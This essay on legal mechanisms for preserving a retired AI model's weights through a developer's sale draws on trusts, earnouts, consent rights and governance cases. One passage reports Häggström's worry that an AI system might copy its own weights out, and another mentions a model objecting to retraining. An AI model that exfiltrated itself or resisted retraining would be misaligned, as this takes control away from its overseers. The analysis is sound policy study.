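A buyer may prefer to make a public promise. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". He added that developers would not have to use Nvidia's hardware and that the platform would keep supporting models "from every model builder".

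The promise is fairly specific, but Huang made it to the public, didn't say how long it would last and named nobody who could enforce it. Writing it into the purchase agreement would not be enough if Hugging Face were the only other party to the promise, because Nvidia would control Hugging Face as soon as the deal closed. Any promise that a buyer makes only to the developer it is acquiring has the same defect.

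Ten weeks later Huang resigned, and Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. The purchase was still pending, and the companies expected it to close in the first half of 2027. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026) reports concern among developers about whether Nvidia will keep to his strategy. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has pledged to keep supporting open-source AI. Nvidia may well keep the promise, but anyone who relied on Huang's personal enthusiasm for open models has lost that reason for confidence. A signed undertaking would bind Nvidia whoever ran it.

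Liberty's bondholders had a similar experience. Malone explained at the time of the 2009 distribution that Liberty had kept Starz and some cash to reassure them. But the distribution Liberty announced in June 2010 included Starz.

Public assurances can still work when many people would notice a breach. More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face, and if Nvidia began to favour its own chips there, they would notice and some would leave. The US Department of Justice has also asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Competition authorities sometimes turn a buyer's assurances into binding conditions, though nothing indicates that they have done so here. But a buyer could delete a retired model's weights without anyone outside the company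 finding out for years, so a public assurance protects stored weights much less than it protects an open website.

### A custodian in waiting

Someone other than the buyer could take over the storage. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw a risk in tying the models' fortunes to Anthropic's. He thought it would be practical for the company to commit to ensuring that, if it ceased to exist, others could take over the weights and keep them until it was safe to release them. He left the details open.

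In the running example, a university archive or a specialist storage firm could sign an agreement with the developer and the trust company now, promising to take over the storage if the developer stops. The parties could settle the price and the security rules years before anyone knew who the buyer would be. They would need a wider trigger than Mowshowitz's because a developer acquired through a reverse triangular merger does not cease to exist. The custody event defined earlier would also cover a planned loss of the last usable copy.

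Developers will worry about secrecy. Mowshowitz himself thinks it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish its old weights, partly because they contain trade secrets, and giving them to a private custodian raises the same worry on a smaller scale. A buyer that pays for exclusive control will not want someone else to hold a copy, even an encrypted one. But if the custodian doesn't receive its copy before the sale, the buyer can refuse to hand it over, and the custodian will have promised to store files it cannot get.

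## Acceleration and prefunding when the developer is sold

A buyer may refuse to sign the undertaking in the successor clause, or a new parent company may refuse to give a guarantee. The trust company can then rely only on the developer, whose new owner did not want the commitment. Acceleration and prefunding make the trust company less dependent on that owner. Acceleration makes a future obligation due immediately, so the $2 million payable in ten years would fall due when the developer was sold. Prefunding moves the money to a third party in advance but keeps the original payment date.

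### One trigger or two

Under a single trigger, the sale alone brings the clause into effect. A double trigger also requires a second event, such as the buyer's refusal to assume the commitment. The terms are common in executive pay. Under a single trigger, all of a manager's unvested shares vest when the company is sold, while under a double trigger they vest only if the new owner also dismisses her or gives her good reason to leave.

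Bond contracts use both. A company with a weak credit rating usually has to offer to buy back its bonds at 101 percent of face value after any change of control. Companies with stronger ratings commonly promise this only if rating agencies also downgrade the bonds below investment grade around the time of the sale. The downgrade condition makes sense because a sale to a rich buyer can make lenders safer. In either case, the bondholder decides whether to sell and will usually keep a bond that trades above 101.

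A reported term in the WhatsApp founders' contract shows how a second trigger can fail. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it awarded Jan Koum about 24.9 million share units and Brian Acton about 12.6 million, vesting over four years (Facebook, 2014). According to Newser's *WhatsApp founders walked away*, which summarises another outlet's report, the founders could leave with "good reason" and receive all their shares if Facebook pushed "additional monetization initiatives", but they still had to be employed by Facebook when the initiative took effect.

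Acton left before receiving his final $850 million in stock (Fortune, 2019). Koum announced his departure with three vesting dates to go, which Fortune (2018) said could cost him as much as $1 billion. Newser reports that Acton tried to use the clause but backed down when Facebook signalled that it would fight. The Next Web's *Facebook already had plans to serve ads on the app before acquisition* reports that he never invoked it. Both could be true if he raised the clause in discussions but made no formal claim.

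On Newser's account, the clause was weak because people could argue about whether a plan or a small test counted as a monetisation initiative, and because Facebook controlled when any initiative took effect. A trigger such as "serious neglect of the weights" would cause similar arguments. The trust company would do better with a second trigger that anyone can verify on a fixed date, such as a missing signature or a failed check of the files.

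The running example can use a single trigger for prefunding and a double trigger for early payment. On a sale, the developer would have to deposit the money with a bank, but the trust company could collect it early only if the buyer refused to sign or the developer could not produce the weights. A buyer that intends to keep the commitment loses little, because the money goes to obligations it would have had to meet anyway. If the deposit also depended on a second event, the new owner might empty the developer's accounts before that event occurred.

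### The rabbi trust

Companies have long used a similar arrangement for executives who defer part of their pay until retirement. These executives face the same risk as the trust company, since the employer may be sold before it pays them. The employer can deposit the money in a "rabbi trust", named after an early tax ruling about a trust that a congregation set up for its rabbi.

The US Internal Revenue Service published a model agreement for these trusts in *Revenue Procedure 92-64* (1992). The agreement has blanks and optional terms, several of which apply only after a change of control. The table shows how a drafter might adapt the main ones.

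| Term in the IRS model | Change for the running example |
|---|---|
| The company may choose a trust that it can revoke until a change of control but not afterwards | Make the trust irrevocable as soon as it receives money |
| The company may agree to deposit enough to cover all benefits within a stated number of days after a change of control | Require the deposit before closing where possible |
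| Optionally, the company may not remove the trustee for a stated number of years after a change of control | Extend the ban to the whole commitment |
| Optionally, the company may not amend named sections for a stated number of years after a change of control | Extend the freeze to the whole commitment |
| The company, or someone it chooses, decides who is entitled to benefits | Give disputes to an independent auditor |
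| Optionally, the company may replace trust assets with others of equal market value | Delete |
| If the company becomes insolvent, the trustee stops paying and holds the assets for its creditors | Delete |

The freeze on amendments matters because the company and the trustee can ordinarily amend the agreement together, although they can never make an irrevocable trust revocable. After a sale, the buyer controls the company's signature. If it could also replace the trustee, it would in effect control both signatures. A freeze of a few years may be enough for an executive close to retirement, but it would expire long before a 50-year storage commitment ends.

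The model's deposit deadline falls after the change of control, when the buyer may already be running the company. The IRS's sample definition partly avoids this by counting shareholder approval of certain mergers as a change of control, since approval normally comes before closing. A company with a short deadline might then have to pay while its old managers were still in charge. But the merger could still collapse after the vote, leaving the company unable to withdraw its deposit.

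The main weakness of a rabbi trust is that the company's creditors can claim its assets, a rule the IRS repeats in *Notice 2000-56* (2000). The trust must allow this in order for executives to postpone income tax. Under the model trust, executives have only "mere unsecured contractual rights" against the company. If someone claiming to be a creditor alleges in writing that the company is insolvent, the trustee must suspend payments while it investigates. A rabbi trust therefore protects executives if a new owner refuses to pay, but not if the company becomes insolvent. A buyer that loads the developer with debt to finance the purchase could cause that insolvency.

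A model has no income tax to postpone, so the developer could use an ordinary irrevocable trust instead. The developer's creditors generally could not reach the trust's assets, although insolvency law lets courts undo some transfers. The developer would still need advice on its own taxes.

Advisers still use the IRS wording. AIA's *Ownership transition* (2026), a template for architecture firms, offers the same option of a trust that becomes irrevocable on a change of control. ThinkAdvisor's *What pre-409A issues were raised by the IRS model rabbi trust* (2024) describes the model trust's official status as "in limbo" since Congress enacted section 409A, a later tax law on deferred pay. That uncertainty is about how employees are taxed, so it matters little for a fund for an AI model.

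### How much to set aside

Suppose storing and auditing the weights costs $50,000 a year in today's money, paid at the end of each year. If the fund earns a real return *r*, meaning a return above inflation, the deposit needed for *n* years at an annual cost *C* is:

> *C* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ *r*

Paying for storage forever requires a fund of *C* ÷ *r*, because the fund then spends only its real return and keeps its purchasing power. A single payment due in ten years requires a fund equal to that payment divided by (1 + *r*)^10. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

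| Real return | 50 years of storage | Perpetual storage | $2 million in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | 5.00 | 1.81 |
| 2% | 1.57 | 2.50 | 1.64 |
| 3% | 1.29 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 4% | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

At a 2 percent return, the two obligations in the running example together require about $3.21 million, which is less than the $4 million in liquid assets that the contract might require the developer to keep. Extending the storage from 50 years to perpetuity would add about $930,000. At a 1 percent return, the same extension would add more than $3 million, so the amount needed to store weights forever depends heavily on what the fund earns.

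The last column assumes that the $2 million rises with inflation. If the contract fixes the dollar amount and inflation is also 2 percent, about $1.35 million would be enough, but the eventual payment would buy less. Audit costs are mostly wages, so they could rise faster than inflation and require more money up front. If annual costs rose 1 percent faster than inflation, 50 years of storage would require about $1.94 million at a 2 percent return, and perpetual storage would require $5 million.

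The deposit needed for storage is proportional to the annual cost. At a 2 percent return, 50 years of storage would require a deposit of about $310,000 if the cost were $10,000 a year, and about $6.3 million if it were $200,000 a year.

The $50,000 is an assumption, and published figures are little help. In *Model weight preservation*, published on Meditations on Digital Minds, Saad reports that three language models each estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year. None used Anthropic's accounts, and their agreement is weak evidence because they are similar systems.

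A rough calculation from storage prices suggests that Saad's figure is plausible for the files alone. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Amazon's list price has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage and about a tenth of a cent for its slowest archive. At those prices, one copy would cost about $550 a year in ordinary storage or $24 in the archive, before any retrieval charges. Three copies in ordinary storage would cost about $1,650 a year.

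Nearly all of the assumed $50,000 would pay for people to guard the files, test them and maintain software that can still run the model. A developer that archived many models together could spread those costs across them, so each might cost much less. The contract should specify what the developer must preserve, because Saad's three language models estimated that keeping all the hardware on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs would cost a million to a hundred million times as much as storing one copy.

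### Delivering the weights instead

A clause that makes "all obligations" due on a sale would do nothing to preserve the weights, because a developer can't complete 50 years of storage early the way a borrower can repay a loan.

The contract could instead replace the storage duty with a duty to deliver an encrypted copy to a custodian. Software customers use a similar arrangement, in which an escrow agent holds the supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. In the running example, the developer should deliver the copy when it signs the contract or retires the model, before any buyer can block the delivery.

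Nobody should be able to open the custodian's copy alone. The parties could split the decryption key among five keyholders so that any three, but no fewer, could reconstruct it. If each keyholder independently had a 10 percent chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.9 percent. A thief would have the same chance of getting three shares if each independently had a 10 percent chance of being stolen. Both risks would be higher if keyholders used the same security firm, because they would be less independent.

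Before encryption, an auditor should confirm that the files match the checksums in the contract and that the model runs. Otherwise the custodian might store a damaged file for decades. The package also needs the model's architecture and the code that runs it. Saad includes both in his definition of weight preservation.

A second copy gives thieves another target. A thief could keep an encrypted copy until there is a way to break the encryption, so the custodian would have to protect even an unreadable copy. Saad discusses an objection by Olle Häggström, who argues that if a developer discovers that a deployed model has extremely dangerous capabilities, keeping the weights could be reckless because outsiders might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its preservation promise in that case, and that it should not have made the promise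 because the case is plausible. Saad finds the concern fairly compelling and expects a promise with safety exceptions to be more credible than an absolute one.

The concern is greater for a recent model than for an old one that freely available software can match, though some dangerous knowledge may not become obsolete. If the commitment is only to preserve the weights, they can stay encrypted, which reduces the risk. The contract could also let an independent security panel order the custodian to destroy its copy. If the buyer could make that decision alone, it could use safety as an excuse to escape the commitment.

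A combined clause might read:

> **Funding and custody.** Before a change of control takes effect, or within 10 days afterwards if the developer is not a party to the deal, the developer must pay the funding amount to the bank named in Schedule 3, as trustee. The funding amount is the present value, at the rate in that schedule, of the remaining storage costs and every payment not yet due. The bank pays the storage costs as they arise and pays the holder on the original dates. If, 30 days after the change of control, the developer has not shown that it has a usable copy of the weights, or the buyer has not signed an undertaking or guarantee that this contract requires, the holder may have the custodian take over the storage at the fund's expense and may immediately collect the money set aside for future payments to it. When the commitment ends, the bank returns any remaining money to the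 developer.

### When a payment becomes a penalty

A holder might want the contract to require payment of far more than the commitment is worth, to deter careless buyers, but American courts limit this. Under section 356 of the Restatement, parties may agree in advance on damages for breach, but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, and an unreasonably large sum is unenforceable as a penalty.

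The UK Supreme Court adopted a more permissive test in *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015). El Makdessi sold control of an advertising business, then broke a promise not to compete with it. Under the sale contract, he lost his right to the unpaid part of the price, and the buyer could buy his remaining shares at a reduced price. The court enforced both terms. It held that a term is a penalty only if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. That interest may go beyond financial compensation, so the test would help a trust company that loses no money when a developer deletes a model.

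Both rules concern the consequences of a breach. If the contract permits a sale and makes the $2 million payable when one occurs, the developer can sell without breaching it, and the penalty rule may not apply. Careful wording does not guarantee this, because courts, especially American ones, look at what a term does as well as what the parties call it. If the developer had to either get the buyer's signature or pay $100 million, the payment would look like a penalty for failing to get the signature.

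Suppose the contract required $20 million if the buyer did not sign the undertaking. The trust company could argue that a lost model is hard to value, which is a factor under section 356. But if the weights still existed and a custodian could store them for $1.57 million, a court would probably ask what the rest of the money was for. $20 million is about six times the combined cost of storage and the $2 million payment. The trust company would have a better chance under the English test, but it would still have to explain why protecting one set of files justified that sum.

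Ordinary acceleration is much safer. Paying the full $2 million ten years early would give the trust company about 22 percent more than the $1.64 million present value. A court might well accept that premium, but the model clause avoids the question by requiring only the present value. The storage deposit is also easy to defend because it pays for the promised service and any surplus goes back to the developer.

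### What the sellers recovered from Johnson & Johnson

Without a deposit, the holder may have to sue a buyer that neglects the commitment. The closest commercial comparison is an earnout, a later payment that a company's sellers receive only if the business meets agreed targets. The sellers, like a model that has been promised something, depend on what the buyer does after closing.

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a medical robotics company, for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones, mostly regulatory approvals. J&J had to pursue the regulatory milestones with the efforts it usually gave its own "priority medical device products". *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports that J&J soon made Auris's surgical robot, iPlatform, compete with its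 own robot, Verb. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects, used iPlatform as a source of parts for Verb, and eventually shelved it. Auris's products met none of the milestones, and J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion.

Fortis Advisors, a professional representative for Auris's former shareholders, sued. The trial court awarded over $1 billion, based on the milestones' expected value when the parties signed the contract, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Expected value accounts for the chance that a product would have missed a milestone anyway. The court could value the lost opportunity this way only because the contract had put a price on each milestone.

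On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld most of the award in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). J&J argued that the contract let it consider ten factors, including profitability and competition, when deciding how much effort to make. LeGrow, by then a justice of the court, wrote in its opinion that those factors let J&J choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but did not let it undermine the milestones for the sake of other business goals.

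The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million milestone for another Auris product. J&J's chief executive had called the milestone almost certain without disclosing that a patient had died in a related study and that regulators were investigating. The contract's limits on remedies did not block the claim, because Auris had never clearly promised not to rely on statements outside the contract.

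The sellers lost on iPlatform's first milestone. The contract tied it to approval through the 510(k) route, which the regulator later closed for that first approval. The trial court had used the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten duty in every Delaware contract, to require J&J to pursue a different route. The Supreme Court reversed because the parties could have anticipated the change and provided for it. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026) puts the reversed award at $300 million.

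The later milestones survived because iPlatform could still have used the 510(k) route for them after a first approval by the other route. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, the final judgment was entered on 26 January 2026, almost seven years after the acquisition, for about $811 million. That is about 35 percent of the maximum earnout.

If a trust company's contract didn't mention a sale, a Delaware court would likewise be unlikely to use the implied covenant to make a buyer assume the commitment, because a sale is at least as foreseeable as a change in medical regulation. The efforts clause is a better precedent. A contract could require the developer, whoever owns it, to protect the stored weights with at least the care it gives backups of its current models. A court could then compare how the developer treated each, much as the trial court compared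 J&J's treatment of iPlatform with its treatment of Velys, its own orthopaedic robot.

Auris's former shareholders could justify years of litigation because more than $2 billion was at stake, but a trust company seeking $2 million on a model's behalf could spend much of that on lawyers. It would also have trouble putting a value on lost storage, since the contract sets no price on the weights' survival.

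A court that acts while the business still exists can restore the control a buyer promised, as the Delaware Court of Chancery did in a more recent case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026). The game company Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more. It also promised that the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep operational control and lose their jobs only for cause. When a new game seemed likely to trigger the earnout, Krafton dismissed all three and took control. The court reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio and left money for later. It also extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for his absence, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026).

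Delay is easier to remedy than deletion of the last copy of the weights, which no court could reverse. The running example gives the trust company 180 days to use its rights after a change of control. The contract could pause this period while the buyer prevents an inspection of the weights.

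## Consent rights held by an independent party

After a sale closes, the trust company can inspect files, collect money and sue. A consent right lets it act earlier, because the developer needs its approval to complete the deal.

The trust company could hold the consent right under its contract with the developer. Alternatively, the developer could issue the trust company a special share and amend the developer's charter, the founding document a corporation files with the state, so that certain transactions need the approval of the holder of that share. A trust could also hold shares that elect directors, who then vote on any sale.

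| | Contract with the holder | Special share with a class vote | Trust that elects directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Steps the developer takes itself, such as signing a merger agreement or selling the weights | Any corporate action the charter lists | Anything that needs board approval, if the trust's directors form a majority and vote together |
| Who can amend it | The developer and the holder together | The board and the shareholders, plus the holder if the change harms the special share's rights | Whoever the trust agreement and the charter name |
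| Whether it survives a merger | Yes, it binds the surviving company | Only if the merger terms preserve the share | Only if the merger terms preserve the trust's shares |

None of the three automatically stops shareholders from selling their own shares. But if a trust elects most of the board, a buyer of those shares does not get control of the company. The special share's advantage is that a merger lacking a vote required by the charter is invalid, whereas a merger that breaks a contract usually stands unless a court stops it in time.

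The special share's weakness is that a merger can cancel it. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a charter gave preferred shareholders a vote on charter amendments that harmed their rights. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that they had no vote on a merger that replaced their shares, because the merger, not a charter amendment, had caused the harm. Avatex later planned to merge into a shell subsidiary and cancel its preferred shares. Its charter gave the preferred shareholders a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and in 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court held that those words entitled them to vote on the merger. The terms of the trust company's special share should include the same words.

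A trust that elects a company's directors cannot tell them how to vote, including on a particular sale. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and in a public benefit corporation they must also weigh its public purpose. The trust can choose people who share its views and, if its powers allow, replace them later.

### Grounds for refusing

If a clause gives the holder "sole discretion", the holder can refuse consent for almost any reason. The implied duty of good faith under section 205 of the Restatement still applies, but courts in Delaware and New York are reluctant to use it to override an express right. A trust company that refused consent because a rival bidder had bribed it would probably still breach that duty.

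If consent is "not to be unreasonably withheld", a court asks whether the holder's reason for refusing relates to what the clause protects. Most of the cases concern leases. A landlord can object to a new tenant's weak finances or planned use of the building, but generally cannot demand a higher rent in return for consent. By analogy, the trust company could refuse a buyer because it had no secure storage, but not because of its politics. Even if a refusal is unreasonable, the buyer's financing may expire before a court rules on it.

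Many clauses require consent without setting a standard for refusing it. New York's highest court held in *Dress Shirt Sales v. Hotel Martinique* (1963) that a landlord could refuse arbitrarily under such a clause. California's Supreme Court held in *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985) that a commercial landlord must have a commercially reasonable objection. In that case, a tenant at San Jose's airport wanted to sell his aircraft business along with its hangar lease, and the landlord demanded more rent before it would consent. Because the default depends on the state and the type of contract, the parties should write the standard into the clause.

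Consent clauses also need a rule for a holder that does not reply. Silence does not normally count as consent, so a trust company that had closed its office or lost the file could hold up a sale by accident. Treating silence as consent would prevent this, but a buyer could then obtain consent by sending its request to an old address and waiting.

### A narrow right

The contract can avoid most arguments about reasonableness by listing the permitted reasons for refusal:

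> **Limited consent.** The developer must obtain the holder's consent before completing a change of control to which it is a party or a transfer that requires a successor's undertaking. The holder may refuse only if (a) the buyer has not signed an undertaking or guarantee that this contract requires; (b) the funding amount is neither on deposit nor irrevocably payable at closing; or (c) the developer has not shown that it, the successor or the custodian will have a usable copy of the weights. A refusal must name the missing item. Silence counts as consent only if it lasts 15 business days after the holder acknowledges receiving all the documents, or after the auditor in Schedule 4 confirms that the holder has received them. The auditor decides any dispute about a missing item within 10 days. The holder must not ask for or accept anything else in return for its consent.

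The buyer already has to sign an undertaking or guarantee under the successor terms. The consent right adds an independent check before closing, and it puts the commitment on the list of approvals that the buyer's lawyers must collect.

With a full veto, the trust company could refuse for any reason, including that the buyer had offered it too little. Suppose a sale would make the developer's shareholders and the buyer $500 million better off in total. A trust company that demanded 5 percent of that gain would receive $25 million, nearly eight times the $3.21 million needed to fund both obligations in the running example. Economists call this hold-up. A buyer that expected this demand would offer $25 million less for the company, so the developer's shareholders would bear the cost and have good reason never to grant the veto. Under the narrow right, the buyer can calculate the price of consent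 from the schedules.

The risk of a missing or late consent also grows with the number of holders. If a developer had 20 retired models with separate holders, and each holder independently had a 98 percent chance of consenting on time, the chance that all 20 would do so is about 67 percent. With 100 holders, it falls to about 13 percent. Having one holder act for every model would avoid this problem, as would the narrow right's deadline.

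A full veto, unlike the narrow right, protects against a buyer who might sign every form, pay the deposit and then treat the model in a way the contract never mentions, for example by retraining a copy for work the model had objected to. OpenAI's refusal to keep supplying Cursor under SpaceX shows the value of being able to act on distrust alone. But if the model's representative cares about retraining, it is better to ask for a promise about retraining, which would bind every buyer. The narrow right is better for protecting a promise of storage and money, particularly if a custodian already has a copy of the weights.

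### The *Moelis* dispute

Delaware law limits how far a company can hand its board's decisions to someone else. Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law puts the business of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

The investment bank Moelis & Company tested that rule with an agreement it signed in 2014, when it went public. The agreement required the company to get advance approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of decision, including budgets, new debt and the appointment of senior officers. It also gave him considerable power over who sat on the board. A pension fund that owned shares in the company sued in 2023.

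In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery held that the approval requirements and several of the terms about the board violated section 141(a) and were void. The company had put them in a contract with a shareholder, and he thought most would have been lawful in the charter or in the terms of a special "golden share". The ruling alarmed lawyers because many listed companies had similar agreements with their founders or investors.

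The legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. It lets a corporation contract with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to require someone's approval before it acts. The board decides what the corporation must receive in exchange, which can include the shareholders' action or inaction, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. A term is still unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful even if the charter contained it, and directors keep their fiduciary duties.

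The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026 in an opinion by Justice Traynor. The court asked whether the company could have adopted the terms by any lawful means, regardless of the means it chose, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*. A charter amendment would have worked, so the terms were at most voidable. Defences based on delay can save a voidable act, as the *XRI* litigation showed. The pension fund had sued about nine years after the agreement, and the court applied a three-year limit by analogy, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*.

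The court therefore did not decide whether the agreement was valid under section 141(a). It also had no need to interpret section 122(18), which excluded lawsuits already pending, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out. Laster's reasoning has lost much of its practical force, but no higher court has rejected it.

Section 122(18) covers contracts with current and prospective shareholders, so it does not help a trust company that owns no shares. The trust company probably does not need it, because Laster distinguished agreements about a company's internal governance from commercial contracts that happen to limit what the company may do. A loan agreement can forbid the borrower to merge without the bank's consent, and this does not mean the bank runs the company. The narrow right resembles a lender's covenant because it protects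 a specific debt and a specific service. If the trust company could veto every merger, or the developer's budget, the right would look much more like a share of the board's power, and the section 141(a) argument would be stronger.

The developer could reduce the remaining risk by putting the right in its charter, as section 141(a) expressly allows, though a listed company would need a shareholder vote. The trust company could also buy shares and sign the contract as a shareholder, so that section 122(18) would apply. In either case, the developer's directors must still act loyally when they agree to the right, so a veto designed to keep them in office could fail.

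### Ben & Jerry's

The longest test of an independent guardian inside a larger company began in 2000, when Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million. The merger agreement gave the subsidiary an independent board with primary responsibility for its social mission and the essential integrity of the brand. The board's independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

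The division lasted two decades without a lawsuit between the two. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could continue selling there. Unilever considered the sale an operational decision, while the board thought it concerned the social mission. The agreement gave each side primary responsibility for its own area but had no clear rule for a transaction that involved both.

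The board sued, but in August 2022, after the sale had closed, a federal judge in New York refused to block the arrangement because the alleged harm was too speculative. The two sides settled in December. According to a second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, Unilever had agreed to respect the board's role and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Ben & Jerry's would choose. The lawsuit accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and objecting to some of the recipients. Ben & Jerry's later alleged that Unilever had also removed its chief executive, David Stever, without the required consultation. Unilever denied breaking its agreements.

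Unilever then separated its ice-cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which began trading as a listed company in December 2025. Ben & Jerry's independent board had no consent right to stop the separation. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield had resigned in September, saying that the company had lost its independence. Within days of the listing, Magnum announced new governance rules for the board, including nine-year term limits. The rules made Anuradha Mittal, who had chaired the board through both lawsuits and led its resistance, ineligible to serve, and she was no longer chair at the start of 2026.

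The arrangement did help Ben & Jerry's stay outspoken for years under a cautious owner, and it produced a settlement. But a holder with the same powers could not have protected a model's weights. It would have learned of the sale too late, argued about whether storage was an operational matter, and then faced a new owner that rewrote the holder's membership rules. The trust company's contract should fix the holder's qualifications and term at signing and give the developer's owners no power to change them.

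### DeepMind and US Steel

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the London AI laboratory to Google in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a private agreement would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or the board's membership.

DeepMind's leaders later wanted a separate legal structure, not just a board within Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for one for years, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. One proposal used a legal form common among British non-profits. Google ended the talks that year without granting independence, and in 2023 it combined DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain. By then DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing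 power, and Google already owned all of it. Its founders had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale in 2014, when they could have made the separate structure a condition.

The US government insisted on consent rights when Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. Nippon Steel completed the purchase in June 2025, after agreeing to give the government a single special share, which carries no right to dividends. Under US Steel's charter, the company needs the consent of President Trump or his designee to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investment, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The president can also appoint a director. After Trump leaves office, the consent right passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

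The right had an effect within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. The administration objected and indicated that it would use the share, and US Steel dropped the plan. The case is strong evidence that a specific right in a charter can change an owner's decision. But the government could also have put pressure on US Steel in other ways, such as through tariffs or procurement contracts. A trust company could be given a similar list of protected matters, but it would not have that other influence.

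### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep part of the board independent of investors. The trust owns one Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, but it carries no vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole. The co-founders' company, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters.

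A merger of Anthropic would ordinarily need a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The founders can block it on their own in the shareholder vote. If they cannot agree, their shares are voted in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

The trust's majority on the board may not be enough to block a merger. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it elects only three of them on its own. It nominates the fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of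 the directors at a meeting decides. If all seven attended, the trust's three could not stop a merger that the other four supported, so the outcome might depend on the director who needed the committee's consent.

This makes the trust weaker than some descriptions imply. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important company decisions. Since its share has no general vote, it would have to do so mainly through its directors. Still, the combination is a serious obstacle to an unwanted buyer. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns the structure could make an unwelcome merger or tender offer more difficult.

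The obstacle will also change over time, and the trust would matter more after Anthropic redeems the Class F share. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing. The company would then stagger its directors' terms over three years, according to KSL. This would slow a hostile buyer because it could not replace all of the elected directors at one meeting.

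Advance notice may be the trust's most relevant right for a model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "protective provisions" that require the company to notify the trust of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), reports that under the charter in force before the stock-market listing, those actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors. But a notice requirement for highly capable models would probably not cover an obsolete one, whose weights a buyer is most likely to neglect. Anthropic could also sell a single old model's weights without a shareholder vote, because they would be far less than substantially all of its assets.

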